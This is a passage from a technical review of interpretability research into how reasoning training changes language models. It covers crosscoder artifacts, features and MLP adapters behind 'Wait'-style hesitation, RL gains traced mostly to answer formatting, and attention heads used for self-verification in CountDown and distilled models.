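Steering with single features also changed the distilled model's behavior. Adding one feature's vector made it work through "What is 5-1?" using coins, a number line, fingers and apples, and at one point it counted down to 1 by mistake. Steering with another feature made it recheck less before settling on an answer.

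Steering the base model was more informative. Some of the features most specific to the base model also fired on reasoning text, but manipulating them did not make the base model correct itself more. Baek and Tegmark concluded that these features probably just represent the word "wait". They give no numbers, but the result is consistent with the backtracking vector's failure in base Llama. Both the new-direction and repurposing hypotheses predict such a failure.

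The October 2025 study *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* started from the word itself. Its researchers trained a crosscoder on layer 15 of the distilled Llama model and its base, then estimated how much each of 32,768 features contributed to the probability of "wait":

contribution ≈ f_j (d_j · g)

Here g is the gradient of that probability with respect to the reasoning model's activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and d_j · g is 0.03, removing the feature should lower the probability by about 6 percentage points. The researchers examined the 50 features with the highest contributions and the 50 with the lowest, which suppress "wait".

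None of the 50 promoting features were specific to the base model. Features labeled as specific to the reasoning model were more common among the suppressing features than among the promoting ones. If the labels are right, training gave the model new features that suppress hesitation as well as new ones that promote it.

Steering with the promoting features often just produced "WaitWait". The suppressing features had more varied effects on the one prompt used for these examples, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. One feature made the model return to its original approach, and another made it repeat that it didn't know.

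The researchers then steered the first 100 tokens of the model's answers to 100 competition problems, using one of four features at a time. The model solved 81 problems without steering. With each of the three suppressing features, it solved between 79 and 84, and its answers were 21 to 39% longer. With the one promoting feature, it solved 61, and its answers were 45% longer. The features clearly affect how the model writes its reasoning, but strengthening them didn't reliably improve the results.

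### How an old feature can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the standard crosscoder mislabels shared features. Both come from its L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

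f_j (|d_j(base)| + |d_j(reasoning)|)

The penalty can shrink a weak decoder vector to nothing. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the reasoning model and 0.1 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.3. A decoder vector of length d then has these losses:

reasoning model: (1 − d)² + 0.3d, which is smallest at d = 0.85

base model: (0.1 − d)² + 0.3d, which is smallest at d = 0

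The feature has a Δ of 1, so it looks completely new, but the base model already represents the concept at a tenth of the strength.

The penalty also doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into two features. Suppose both models represent a concept equally, with decoder vectors of length 1 and an activation of 2. A single shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The crosscoder can therefore learn one feature that appears to exist only in the base model and another that appears to exist only in the reasoning model, even though both represent the same concept.

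Minder and colleagues devised a check for these errors. They take the direction of a supposedly new feature and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations when the feature is active. The ratio of the base model's multiple to the other model's is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one. In the table, a feature counts as mislabeled if this ratio is above 0.6. The table also includes BatchTopK, a variant that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text instead of penalizing length. Training with BatchTopK favors one shared feature over two separate ones because the shared feature takes up fewer of the limited active slots.

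| Model before → after training | Features labeled new, L1 | Of these, mislabeled | Features labeled new, BatchTopK | Of these, mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B → chat version | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → chat version | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → Nemotron version | 59 | 98% | 0 | none |

The Nemotron model in the last row is a distilled reasoning model that Nvidia trained further with a long run of RL. Of the 59 features that the L1 crosscoder labeled as new, 58 were already present before RL, and the BatchTopK crosscoder found no new features. This is evidence against RL creating new directions, but only when RL starts from a model already trained on reasoning text.

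Both studies of distilled models in the previous section used L1 crosscoders, so their labels for which features are new are unreliable. The Llama study warns about this in its own labels. The error rate varies too much between model pairs to estimate how many of the features were really new.

BatchTopK crosscoders can make the opposite mistake and miss new features. They select features by total benefit to both models, so they favor a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a new one that reduces it by 1 in only one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested such crosscoders on ten models with known changes from narrow fine-tuning, and they recovered the relevant features in only four or five, depending on the settings. Finding no new features in the Nemotron model therefore doesn't prove that there are none. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026)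 reserves some features for each model in advance, but shared concepts can still end up among the reserved features.

Even a perfect crosscoder couldn't distinguish a concept that training created from an old one that has become active in different contexts. Minder and colleagues call this an open problem. In the two Gemma models, they found 109 pairs of features, one labeled base-only and one chat-only, that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. The models used a shared direction at different times, as the timing hypothesis predicts, and the L1 crosscoder represented the difference as a new feature.

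*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* describes an experiment that relies less on finding new features. The model didn't learn to reason when researchers kept supervised fine-tuning from changing the features shared by both models, but it did learn when they protected only the features found solely in the base model. This favors reuse over creation, but shared features usually make up most of a crosscoder's dictionary, so protecting them may prevent most kinds of learning.

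### Whether the features track reasoning or only its vocabulary

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. If those passages contain both self-correction and the word "Wait", the feature could represent either one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs tend to pick out the word.

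They argue that a word is a single stable pattern, while reasoning takes many forms. Suppose a reasoning passage adds 1 along the direction for "Wait", plus a vector of about the same total length spread over 100 other directions, so that each of those typically receives about 0.1. An SAE with an L1 penalty removes small contributions. If it subtracts 0.3 from every contribution and sets those below 0.3 to zero, the part for "Wait" survives at 0.7, while each of the others exceeds 0.3 only about 0.3% of the time. The features therefore capture almost none of the half of the original signal that represented something other than the word.

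To test this in real models, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 SAE features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature. This made 45 to 90% of the features significantly more active, depending on the combination. In the distilled Llama model, it did so for 77% of the features chosen from mathematical reasoning and 59% of those chosen from more general reasoning.

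The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining features. Gemini wrote passages without reasoning that strongly activated a feature, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature almost stopped firing. It found such counterexamples for every feature, and none of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

That definition is strict, since a feature must fire on reasoning in any wording and not on reasoning vocabulary elsewhere. A model could backtrack by combining many features that each fail this test. It is also unclear whether a feature for something uncontroversial, such as French text, would pass after an equally determined search for counterexamples. Ma and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs rather than crosscoders. Still, their results make it unsafe to infer from a label such as "self-reflection"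 that a feature detects mistakes. Baek and Tegmark accepted the simpler explanation for their base-model features, and it could apply to the distilled model's features too.

### Describing the change instead of the models

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid having to sort features into old and new. They take a reasoning model, replace each of its MLPs with the one from the base model, and add a sparse adapter that learns to make up the difference:

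new MLP output = MLP_base(x) + T(x)

T(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The input x is the residual stream just before the MLP. Each row of W_enc detects one pattern in x, and the matching column of W_dec is the vector added to the stream when that pattern is present. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty keeps most features inactive. Training adjusts only the adapter to reproduce the reasoning model's activations and next-token probabilities.

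The detailed analysis covers R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on samples from DeepSeek-R1. The adapter has 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total. On average, 1.4 features are active per token.

Without an adapter, the reasoning model with base MLPs hardly reasons. Its answers on four benchmarks average 1,237 tokens and 29.4% accuracy, compared with 7,216 tokens and 55.2% with the adapter. The changes in the MLPs are therefore necessary for most of the model's long reasoning. They may not be sufficient, because both versions keep the attention layers from the reasoning model.

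GPT-5-mini sorted the features based on the examples that activate them most strongly and the words they promote. About 48% concerned general language, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% concerned mathematics, science or code. Only about 9% concerned behaviors distinctive of reasoning models. Some of these promote the word "Wait", some detect particular phrases, and some respond to more abstract stages of reasoning, such as revisiting an assumption.

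Hu and colleagues tested each group by adding it to a small set of "template" features, described below, and by removing it from the full adapter. The table shows the average changes across the four benchmarks.

| Group | Features | Accuracy and length when added | Accuracy and length when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16,200 | +3.1 points, +2,729 tokens | −2.9 points, −4,422 tokens |
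| Mathematics, science and code | 64,500 | +1.3 points, +283 tokens | −1.7 points, −1,186 tokens |
| General language | 84,700 | +2.0 points, +898 tokens | −2.7 points, −2,240 tokens |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that the reasoning features mainly affect length, while the other groups have more effect on accuracy for each token they add. But the reasoning group, though the smallest, also had the largest effect on accuracy. The accuracy differences between groups are small, so the result doesn't support a clean division between style features and skill features.

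The template features may matter more for accuracy than any of these groups. With only those features, the model averaged 46.5% accuracy, compared with 29.4% without an adapter. Part of the improvement probably comes from basic coherence, since the model without an adapter produced repetitive text in about 32% of its answers.

### What happens just before one "Wait"

To see how the features produce hesitation, Hu and colleagues traced a single prediction the model made while finding every number base b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, so b + 7 must divide 56, which gives b = 21 and b = 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly wrote that the two bases add up to 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

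The researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the prediction. The largest contributions to "Wait" came from adapter features that directly promote hesitation words. Working backward, two kinds of input activated these features:

- Template features, which fire on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns. They are present throughout the answer and could tell the model that it is in a reasoning conversation.
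- Signals that reach the output features from the words of the text through the base model's MLPs and the attention layers, without passing through any other adapter feature.

Earlier hesitation words also contributed to the prediction. Hu and colleagues attribute this to induction, a common mechanism by which language models repeat patterns from earlier in a text.

The proposed answer, 70, did not contribute meaningfully. The graph also contained no adapter feature for checking the answer or expressing doubt. Graphs for other uses of "Wait", including one where the model responded to a typo in the prompt, looked similar. Hu and colleagues conclude that the changed MLPs trigger hesitation "reflexively" from representations that the base model already computes.

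This is closest to the repurposing hypothesis, because the base model already produces the signal and training adds the response to it. The added response helps explain why the backtracking vector worked only in the distilled Llama model, since the vector would have no effect on MLPs that lack that response.

The graph can't show whether the old signal represents a flaw in the reasoning. The base MLPs could already perform some verification, which would appear in the graph as an unexplained input because the adapter describes only what changed. The attention layers are another possible source, since training changed them too and the adapter doesn't break those changes down. Or the signal could just indicate that a result has been stated, in which case hesitation would be mostly a habit. The "Wait" after a correct answer fits this last explanation, but one example can't establish it.

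Even the response may be less new than it looks, because the adapter would also use features to represent a change that only rotated or strengthened the output of an existing MLP computation.

### Removing the hesitation features

Hu and colleagues then searched the whole adapter for features of the same two kinds. They found 4,812 output features whose ten most promoted tokens included "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 template features. Together these make up about 2.5% of the adapter.

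Removing all 5,623 features lowered the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers, from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens on one set of competition problems. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Most of the 5,623 features were chosen because they promote hesitation words, so the fall in "wait" is unsurprising, and the effects on length and accuracy are more informative. Accuracy stayed about the same on three of the four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest, AIME 2025.

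The opposite test started from the reasoning model with base MLPs and added features. Template features alone produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, and output features alone produced 1.5. Both together restored the full rate of 5.5 and about three quarters of the response length. The output features therefore depend on a constant signal from the prompt, so when the model hesitates depends partly on whether it is in a reasoning conversation.

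These results describe the model with the adapter, which only approximates the real reasoning model. When Hu and colleagues suppressed the same features in that model, its answers also became shorter, but accuracy fell more. The method was crude, since they had to subtract the features' effects at half strength to keep the text coherent.

Much of this distilled model's hesitation thus seems unnecessary for getting the right answer, as the format hypothesis predicts. Hesitation may still help on hard problems, given the drop on AIME. Hu and colleagues also trained adapters for QwQ-32B, whose training included RL, but traced hesitation only in the distilled model.

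### Following the same features through RL

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a study from September 2026, followed features during RL itself. Separate SAEs trained on separate checkpoints would number their features arbitrarily, so the researchers trained one SAE on activations from all the checkpoints combined and then kept it fixed. Feature 4974, for example, refers to the same direction throughout. They measured its drift as

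drift = mean activation at the last checkpoint − mean activation before RL

If RL created a new direction that the SAE learned to represent, the feature for that direction would have near-zero activation at the start of training and positive activation later.

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, so it isn't strictly a base model. The researchers saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps of RL on mathematics problems. Most of the change was gradual and concentrated in about ten of the 12,288 features at layer 27, very close to the output. The largest drift at that layer was more than four times the largest at layer 6.

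The strengthened features fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the starts of new steps and the symbols that enclose formulas. The weakened features fired on the people, objects and units in a problem and on connecting phrases. None of the main strengthened features concerned backtracking or verification.

However, the design makes such features hard to detect. The researchers measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they would have missed a signal that appears only during the answer, such as after a mistake. The SAE also left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a new direction could be in that part without affecting the measured drift.

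### Why most of the recovered gain is format

The RL reward required a correct number inside an answer tag or a box. Du and colleagues therefore graded answers in two ways. Strict grading requires both the right number and the required format, while lenient grading accepts the right number in any format. They also recorded the tag rate, the share of answers in the required format. Roughly,

strict accuracy ≈ lenient accuracy × tag rate

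In one example, the original model worked out that the answer was 7 but didn't put it in a tag, so strict grading marked it wrong. After RL, the model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag.

To test whether the strengthened features cause the improvement, the researchers added the features' directions to the original model's activations at layer 27. The table shows the results in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

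| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 [2.3–10.5] | 27.5 [20.3–36.1] | 9.2 [5.2–15.7] |
| Steered, strength 5 | 7.5 [4.0–13.6] | 25.0 [18.1–33.4] | 31.7 [24.0–40.4] |
| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2 [13.1–27.1] | 33.3 [25.5–42.2] | 60.0 [51.1–68.3] |
| Steered, strength 15 | 11.7 [7.1–18.6] | 20.0 [13.8–28.0] | 46.7 [38.0–55.6] |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0 [0.0–3.1] | 0.8 [0.1–4.6] | 3.3 [1.3–8.3] |
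| After RL | 17.5 [11.7–25.3] | 30.8 [23.3–39.6] | 53.3 [44.4–62.0] |

According to the abstract, steering recovers about 80% of RL's gain, but the paper doesn't show the calculation. At the best steering strength, the share of the strict-accuracy gain recovered is (19.2 − 5.0) / (17.5 − 5.0), or about 114%. The intervals are wide because the test was small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 120 problems, with 6 correct answers at baseline, 23 with steering and 21 with RL.

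By the formula above, format alone accounts for about 87% of the predicted gain in strict accuracy. If RL had raised the tag rate from 9.2% to 53.3% but left lenient accuracy at 27.5%, predicted strict accuracy would have risen from 2.5% to 14.7%. With the actual lenient accuracy after RL, the prediction is 16.4%. Lenient accuracy rose by only 4 problems with RL and 7 with steering, well within the margin of error. An earlier analysis by the same team graded only leniently, used excessive steering strengths, and concluded that steering didn't work.

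Steering at layer 27 of 28 also limits what the experiment can show. Hardly any computation remains after that layer, so a constant vector mostly makes certain tokens more likely at every position, much like the last-layer vector that favored "To".

Showing the original model a few worked examples had a similar effect on easy problems. In a separate evaluation, the examples raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the RL-trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL-trained model reached 61.4%. Prompting recovered about 97% of RL's gain on GSM8K but only 36% on MATH-500.

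### Arithmetic features that the model needs but steering can't supply

Du and colleagues also looked for features involved in the calculations. They selected features that were active in the original model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard mathematics from trivial prompts, grew stronger on several benchmarks, and were prominent late in an answer.

Removing these features from the RL-trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than 1 point. The damaged model still wrote orderly solutions but got numbers and intermediate results wrong. Its scores on general knowledge and logical deduction hardly changed, so the features seem to serve arithmetic rather than reasoning in general.

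The best method of adding the features to the original model, which held them at a chosen activation level, raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. The RL-trained model kept these features active throughout its answers, while their activity faded in the original model. Du and colleagues infer that arithmetic depends on a process the model must sustain, and that a fixed intervention can't replace it.

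If these features come from layer 27, like most in the study, a simpler possible explanation is that they carry the results of calculations done in earlier layers. Erasing them would then cause mistakes, but strengthening them by a fixed amount wouldn't supply the correct number. Under either explanation, the experiment shows that a model can depend on a feature even when adding that feature to another model achieves little. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the receiving model lacks the direction.

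### Whether longer RL adds more

The researchers checked whether RL had made new problems solvable for a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took 29 GSM8K problems that the model solved after RL but that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, every problem had at least one correct answer. On average, 23.5% of the samples were correct. RL made existing solutions more likely on these fairly easy problems, but 29 problems are too few to settle the wider dispute about repeated sampling.

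Longer training gave a different result. The first run had leveled off because its learning rate had decayed, so the researchers continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. They report that lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, while the tag rate rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. If the test again had 120 problems, that is 13 more correct answers, a modest gain that format can't explain. Features gained about 86% of their added strength in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly.

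A model could get better at arithmetic by forming new features or by using old ones more reliably, and accuracy alone can't show which happened. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark to distinguish the two. They designed it so that they know the target features and can check whether RL creates them. The September text reports no results from the benchmark.

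## Verification heads before and after training

Hu and colleagues found no feature for checking answers in the circuit that led a distilled model to write "Wait", but they analyzed only the changes in the MLPs. Verification is more likely to be found in attention, because checking usually means comparing a result with earlier text, and only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. The clearest evidence comes from a small RL-trained model that needs only a few attention heads to recognize a correct answer. Those heads belong to a wider group that its base model also relies on when the prompt contains worked examples.

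### What an attention head does

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At every token position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, and the weights add up to 1. It then gathers information in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream:

head output at position i = sum over j of a_ij W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the activation at position j, and a_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what information the head copies and how it writes that information. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the number 28 in the prompt, its output mostly carries information about that number. Later layers can compare the number with the latest result.

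Researchers can test whether a head matters for a behavior by ablating the head, which means setting its output to zero, and seeing whether the behavior disappears. This shows whether the model needs the head, but not whether the head alone would produce the behavior. Zeroing can also do damage unrelated to the behavior, because it removes the part of the head's output that is the same for every input, and later layers may depend on that part. Replacing the output with its average across inputs avoids this problem.

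Researchers can also edit a head's output instead of removing the head. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*. They marked every reasoning step that contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", identified the 7% of heads whose outputs best predicted the mark, and shifted those outputs after each step. On one problem, the model normally took 17 steps. It took 12 when they suppressed the marked kind of reasoning and 45 when they amplified it, and it got the right answer each time. Editing the 7% of heads that predicted the mark worst hardly changed the number of steps. The most predictive heads therefore influence the course of the reasoning, but the keywords don't separate verification from backtracking.

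### A task with a visible verdict

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun et al., 2025) isolates verification by using CountDown, a task in which verification is easy to see. The model receives three or four numbers and must combine them to reach a target. For example, given 20, 14 and 40, it can reach a target of 28 with 40 × 14 / 20.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on this task with R1-Zero's approach. The trained model always writes its reasoning in the same format, with one attempted combination per line, followed by a verdict of either "(this works)" or, when the target is 28, "(not 28)". The researchers therefore knew exactly where each check occurred in the text.

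They first looked for a direction that represents the verdict. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on about 328,000 activations to predict whether the model had just reached the target. The probes read the activation one token before the opening parenthesis. The next token is the same for both verdicts, so the probes couldn't succeed just by detecting which word was about to appear. Accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers.

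Adding a probe's direction to the later layers could change the model's verdict on its answer. In one example, the model had reached 52 when the target was 46, but with steering it wrote "Yes, we got it!" The researchers give only a few such examples and treat steering as a side experiment.

They then used the probes to find related parts of the MLPs. The output of each MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

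MLP output = sum over k of m_k v_k

The weight m_k depends on the input, while the vector v_k is fixed. In each layer, the researchers selected the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 most similar to its "unsolved" direction. Under the logit lens, many of the "solved" vectors promote words such as "correct" and "exactly", and many of the "unsolved" vectors promote words for failure, often in Chinese.

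Zeroing the "solved" vectors in the second half of the model made it less certain, but it still accepted correct solutions. The probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives inconsistent figures). Zeroing the "unsolved" vectors as well had a stronger effect. An inactive "unsolved" vector has a slightly negative weight in this model, so it pushes weakly toward success, and zeroing it removes that push.

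### Three heads that the model needs

Next, the researchers looked for the heads that supply the MLPs with the information. They selected heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model had reached a correct answer. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 met this condition, and all but one were in layer 22 or earlier. The researchers call them previous-token heads because they attend to earlier occurrences of the current token.

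To narrow these down, they calculated from the weights how strongly each head's output would activate the "solved" vectors. They then disabled heads in order of this score until verification failed completely, which took three heads, all in layer 17.

The test used 300 problems that the model had originally solved and marked as solved. The researchers disabled the heads whenever a verdict was due and let the model write 100 tokens. They counted a success if the model reached the solution but never accepted it, and a partial success if it first rejected the solution and later accepted it. Disabling all 33 heads gave a near-perfect success rate, as did disabling only the three. For comparison, they also disabled random sets of 33 and 3 heads, five times each.

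Without the three heads, the model kept rejecting correct solutions and trying new combinations. The "solved" vectors mostly lost their activation, and many dropped to near zero or below. This supports a simple account in which the heads bring in information about the target, the MLPs respond to a match, and the model writes "this works".

Besides the three heads, other sets also work. Ranking the heads by their attention to the target produced a set of eight, and ranking them by similarity to the probe produced a set of 17. Head 14 in layer 17 appears in every set. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the heads as a necessary part of a possibly larger circuit.

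The test also covers only one kind of error. All 300 problems had correct solutions, so it shows that the model needs these heads to accept a right answer but leaves open whether it needs them to reject a wrong one. The model may produce "not" by default when the heads detect no match, since most attempts in CountDown fail.

### The same heads in the base model

Lee and colleagues then repeated the test on the base model, Qwen2.5-3B. They prompted it with five solved problems in the RL-trained model's format, and it solved new problems the same way. Disabling the 33 heads again almost always stopped it from initially accepting correct solutions, if partial successes are counted. Disabling the three heads worked less often.

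They hypothesize that RL strengthened an existing verification mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. The result for the 33 heads is good evidence for the first part, that the mechanism already existed, which counts against RL having created a new direction. Before any RL, the base model attended to the target through these heads and needed them for its verdict.

The timing hypothesis requires that the base model already connected a match to a verdict, which is less clear. The five examples in the prompt show "this works" after a match, so they may have supplied a connection that the model would otherwise have to learn through RL. If so, the result would also fit repurposing. Either way, the base model needed only five examples to use the signal, so RL had little to add to the comparison itself.

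The evidence that RL concentrated the mechanism is weaker. The researchers picked the three heads because disabling them worked in the RL-trained model, so we should expect disabling them to work less well in any other model. A fairer test would repeat the selection in the base model and compare how many heads must be disabled in each. The prompts also differed, because the base model was given five examples and the RL-trained model needed none. The examples contain other numbers and verdicts that the base model can draw on, which could spread verification over more heads even if training had changed nothing. Giving the RL-trained model the same five examples would settle this.

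Earlier work also makes strengthening plausible. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning improved an existing circuit for entity tracking (keeping track of which object is where). *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists that study among several that found that post-training reused parts of the starting model.

CountDown answers are also unusually easy to verify because the prompt contains the target number. Text is full of repeated names and numbers, so any good language model learns to notice matches. Checking a proof or an intermediate calculation requires the model to work out what the result should have been. Lee and colleagues speculate that similar directions are involved in such cases, but they haven't tested this.

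### A distilled model that corrects the verdict

They also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with the same kind of prompt. To find its verification vectors, they took the probe direction from the smaller model and translated it with a linear map fitted between the two models' token embeddings. The resulting MLP vectors again promoted words for success and failure.

Disabling heads was less effective in this model. With a threshold of 5% attention to the target, 552 of its 1,920 heads qualified. The researchers narrowed these to 351, or 18% of all heads, and achieved a near-perfect success rate only by counting partial successes. With the original 10% threshold, the full success rate was 0.4% and the partial success rate was 25%.

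In the typical partial success, the model rejected a correct solution and then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This corrected a real mistake, unlike the "Wait" in the last section, which followed a correct answer. Lee and colleagues take the correction as a hint of a larger verification circuit. A simpler possibility is that the second check used the same heads as the first, since the method disables them only when the model is due to give a verdict in the fixed format.

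The comparison can't show what distillation changed, because the 14B model is much larger than the 3B one and the researchers did not test the 14B model's base model.

### Attention heads that emerge in training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) make a broader comparison in *Thinking Sparks!* and reach a different conclusion. They report that training on reasoning produces new, specialized attention heads, and that the number of new heads depends on the training method. They trained their main starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO (the RL algorithm used for R1-Zero) and separately with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text. They also studied DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

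For each model they extracted a circuit, a small set of connections that account for much of a chosen output. The method compares two inputs with the same problem but different openings to the answer. One opening is typical of a reasoning model ("Okay, so I have this problem") and the other of the original model ("To determine the…"). Each connection from a component u to a later component v then receives a score:

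score = (z_u − z′_u) · (average gradient at v)

z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u for the two inputs. The gradient measures how much the final prediction changes with what v receives, averaged over a series of blends of the two inputs. The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, simplified the circuit with a cutoff of 0.1, and noted which heads remained. A head is "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not the original model's.

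| Model | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Original model | 56 |
| Distilled by DeepSeek | 32 new |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34 new |
| GRPO on competition-style mathematics | 19 new |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 new |

About two thirds of the original heads stayed in the circuit after distillation. Most of the heads that appeared during supervised training also stayed to the end. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and Park and colleagues mention only one new head, at step 2,500 of one run. This difference resembles the one between RL and distillation in the hybrid experiments. But when they repeated the work with Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO activated many more heads and looked more like supervised training, so the difference may depend on the starting model.

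### Whether an emergent head is new

Training adds no heads to a model, so an emergent head is an existing head whose score has risen past the cutoff. The score can rise even if the head itself doesn't change. Suppose a head's outputs for the two inputs differ by (2, 0), and the average gradient is (0.04, 1). The score is 0.08, which is below the cutoff. If training changes only the later layers and the gradient becomes (0.06, 1), the score rises to 0.12 and crosses it. The head's outputs are the same as before, but later layers respond to them more strongly, as the repurposing hypothesis predicts.

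Park and colleagues also calculate a graded measure of change:

E = (importance after − importance before) / (importance after + importance before)

A head with no importance before training gets a value of 1, while the head in the example gets 0.2. They find that the heads with large changes are broadly the ones that appear often in the circuits, so the cutoff probably doesn't create the whole effect.

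The choice of inputs is a bigger problem. For the original model, the ordinary opening is the main input and the reasoning-style opening is the contrast, but these roles are reversed for the trained models, so some heads could enter the circuit because the text differs, even if their weights are the same. The openings also come before any calculation or check, so the circuits may mostly capture how a model starts to sound like a reasoning model. The comparison with the distilled model is also less direct because DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math, not the instruct version used as the baseline here.

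Head 8 in layer 0 and head 1 in layer 5 emerged under supervised training and in both GRPO runs, which hints at reuse. If each run's new heads were drawn at random from the 280 outside the original circuit, we would expect only about 0.2 heads to be common to all three. The original weights may have made these two heads easy to add to the circuit, although using the same pairs of openings could also favor the same heads.

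*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives a more direct example of RL working through existing heads, though it concerns switching reasoning on and off rather than verification. Qwen3 models skip long reasoning when the prompt contains an empty thinking section. Only five to seven heads in each model give that section at least 10% of their attention, and a small set of heads carries most of the signal that keeps the original model from reasoning at length. RL changed the models' behavior through the same heads.

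### What happens without the emergent heads

Park and colleagues tested how important the new heads are by disabling five to ten of them at a time in the distilled models. For comparison, they disabled heads found only in the original model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Distilled model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
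|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Original model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Original model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

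In the smaller model, disabling the emergent heads lowered every score. But disabling the original model's heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more, and disabling the TriviaQA heads destroyed the model's performance. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a head is specialized for reasoning. In the larger model, disabling the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score by 13 points, or four problems out of 30.

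The researchers set the heads' outputs to zero because replacing them with averages hardly distinguished the groups. In a pilot with the smaller model, that gentler method lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, whether applied to emergent or original heads. The differences in the table may therefore partly reflect how much the model depends on each group's constant output.

Disabling reasoning heads also affected models that had no reasoning training. It lowered the AMC score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 38.5% to 35.6% and raised that of the 7B version from 32.5% to 43.3%. If the heads had become functional only through reasoning training, disabling them should have had no effect in these models.

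Amplifying the heads in the original model also gave unclear results. Park and colleagues multiplied the outputs of heads from an early GRPO circuit by 1.3, which raised the MATH score from 56% to 60%. Halving them instead raised it to 63%. Both changes lowered the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. If the heads carried out a useful reasoning step, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

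I think these results are good evidence that training shifts importance among attention heads, but weak evidence that it builds new mechanisms. They also provide little evidence about verification, because the method doesn't isolate it.

### Verification vectors and base models

Researchers have tested verification less directly than backtracking. As of December 2026, no one seems to have taken a verification vector from a reasoning model and added it to that model's base model.

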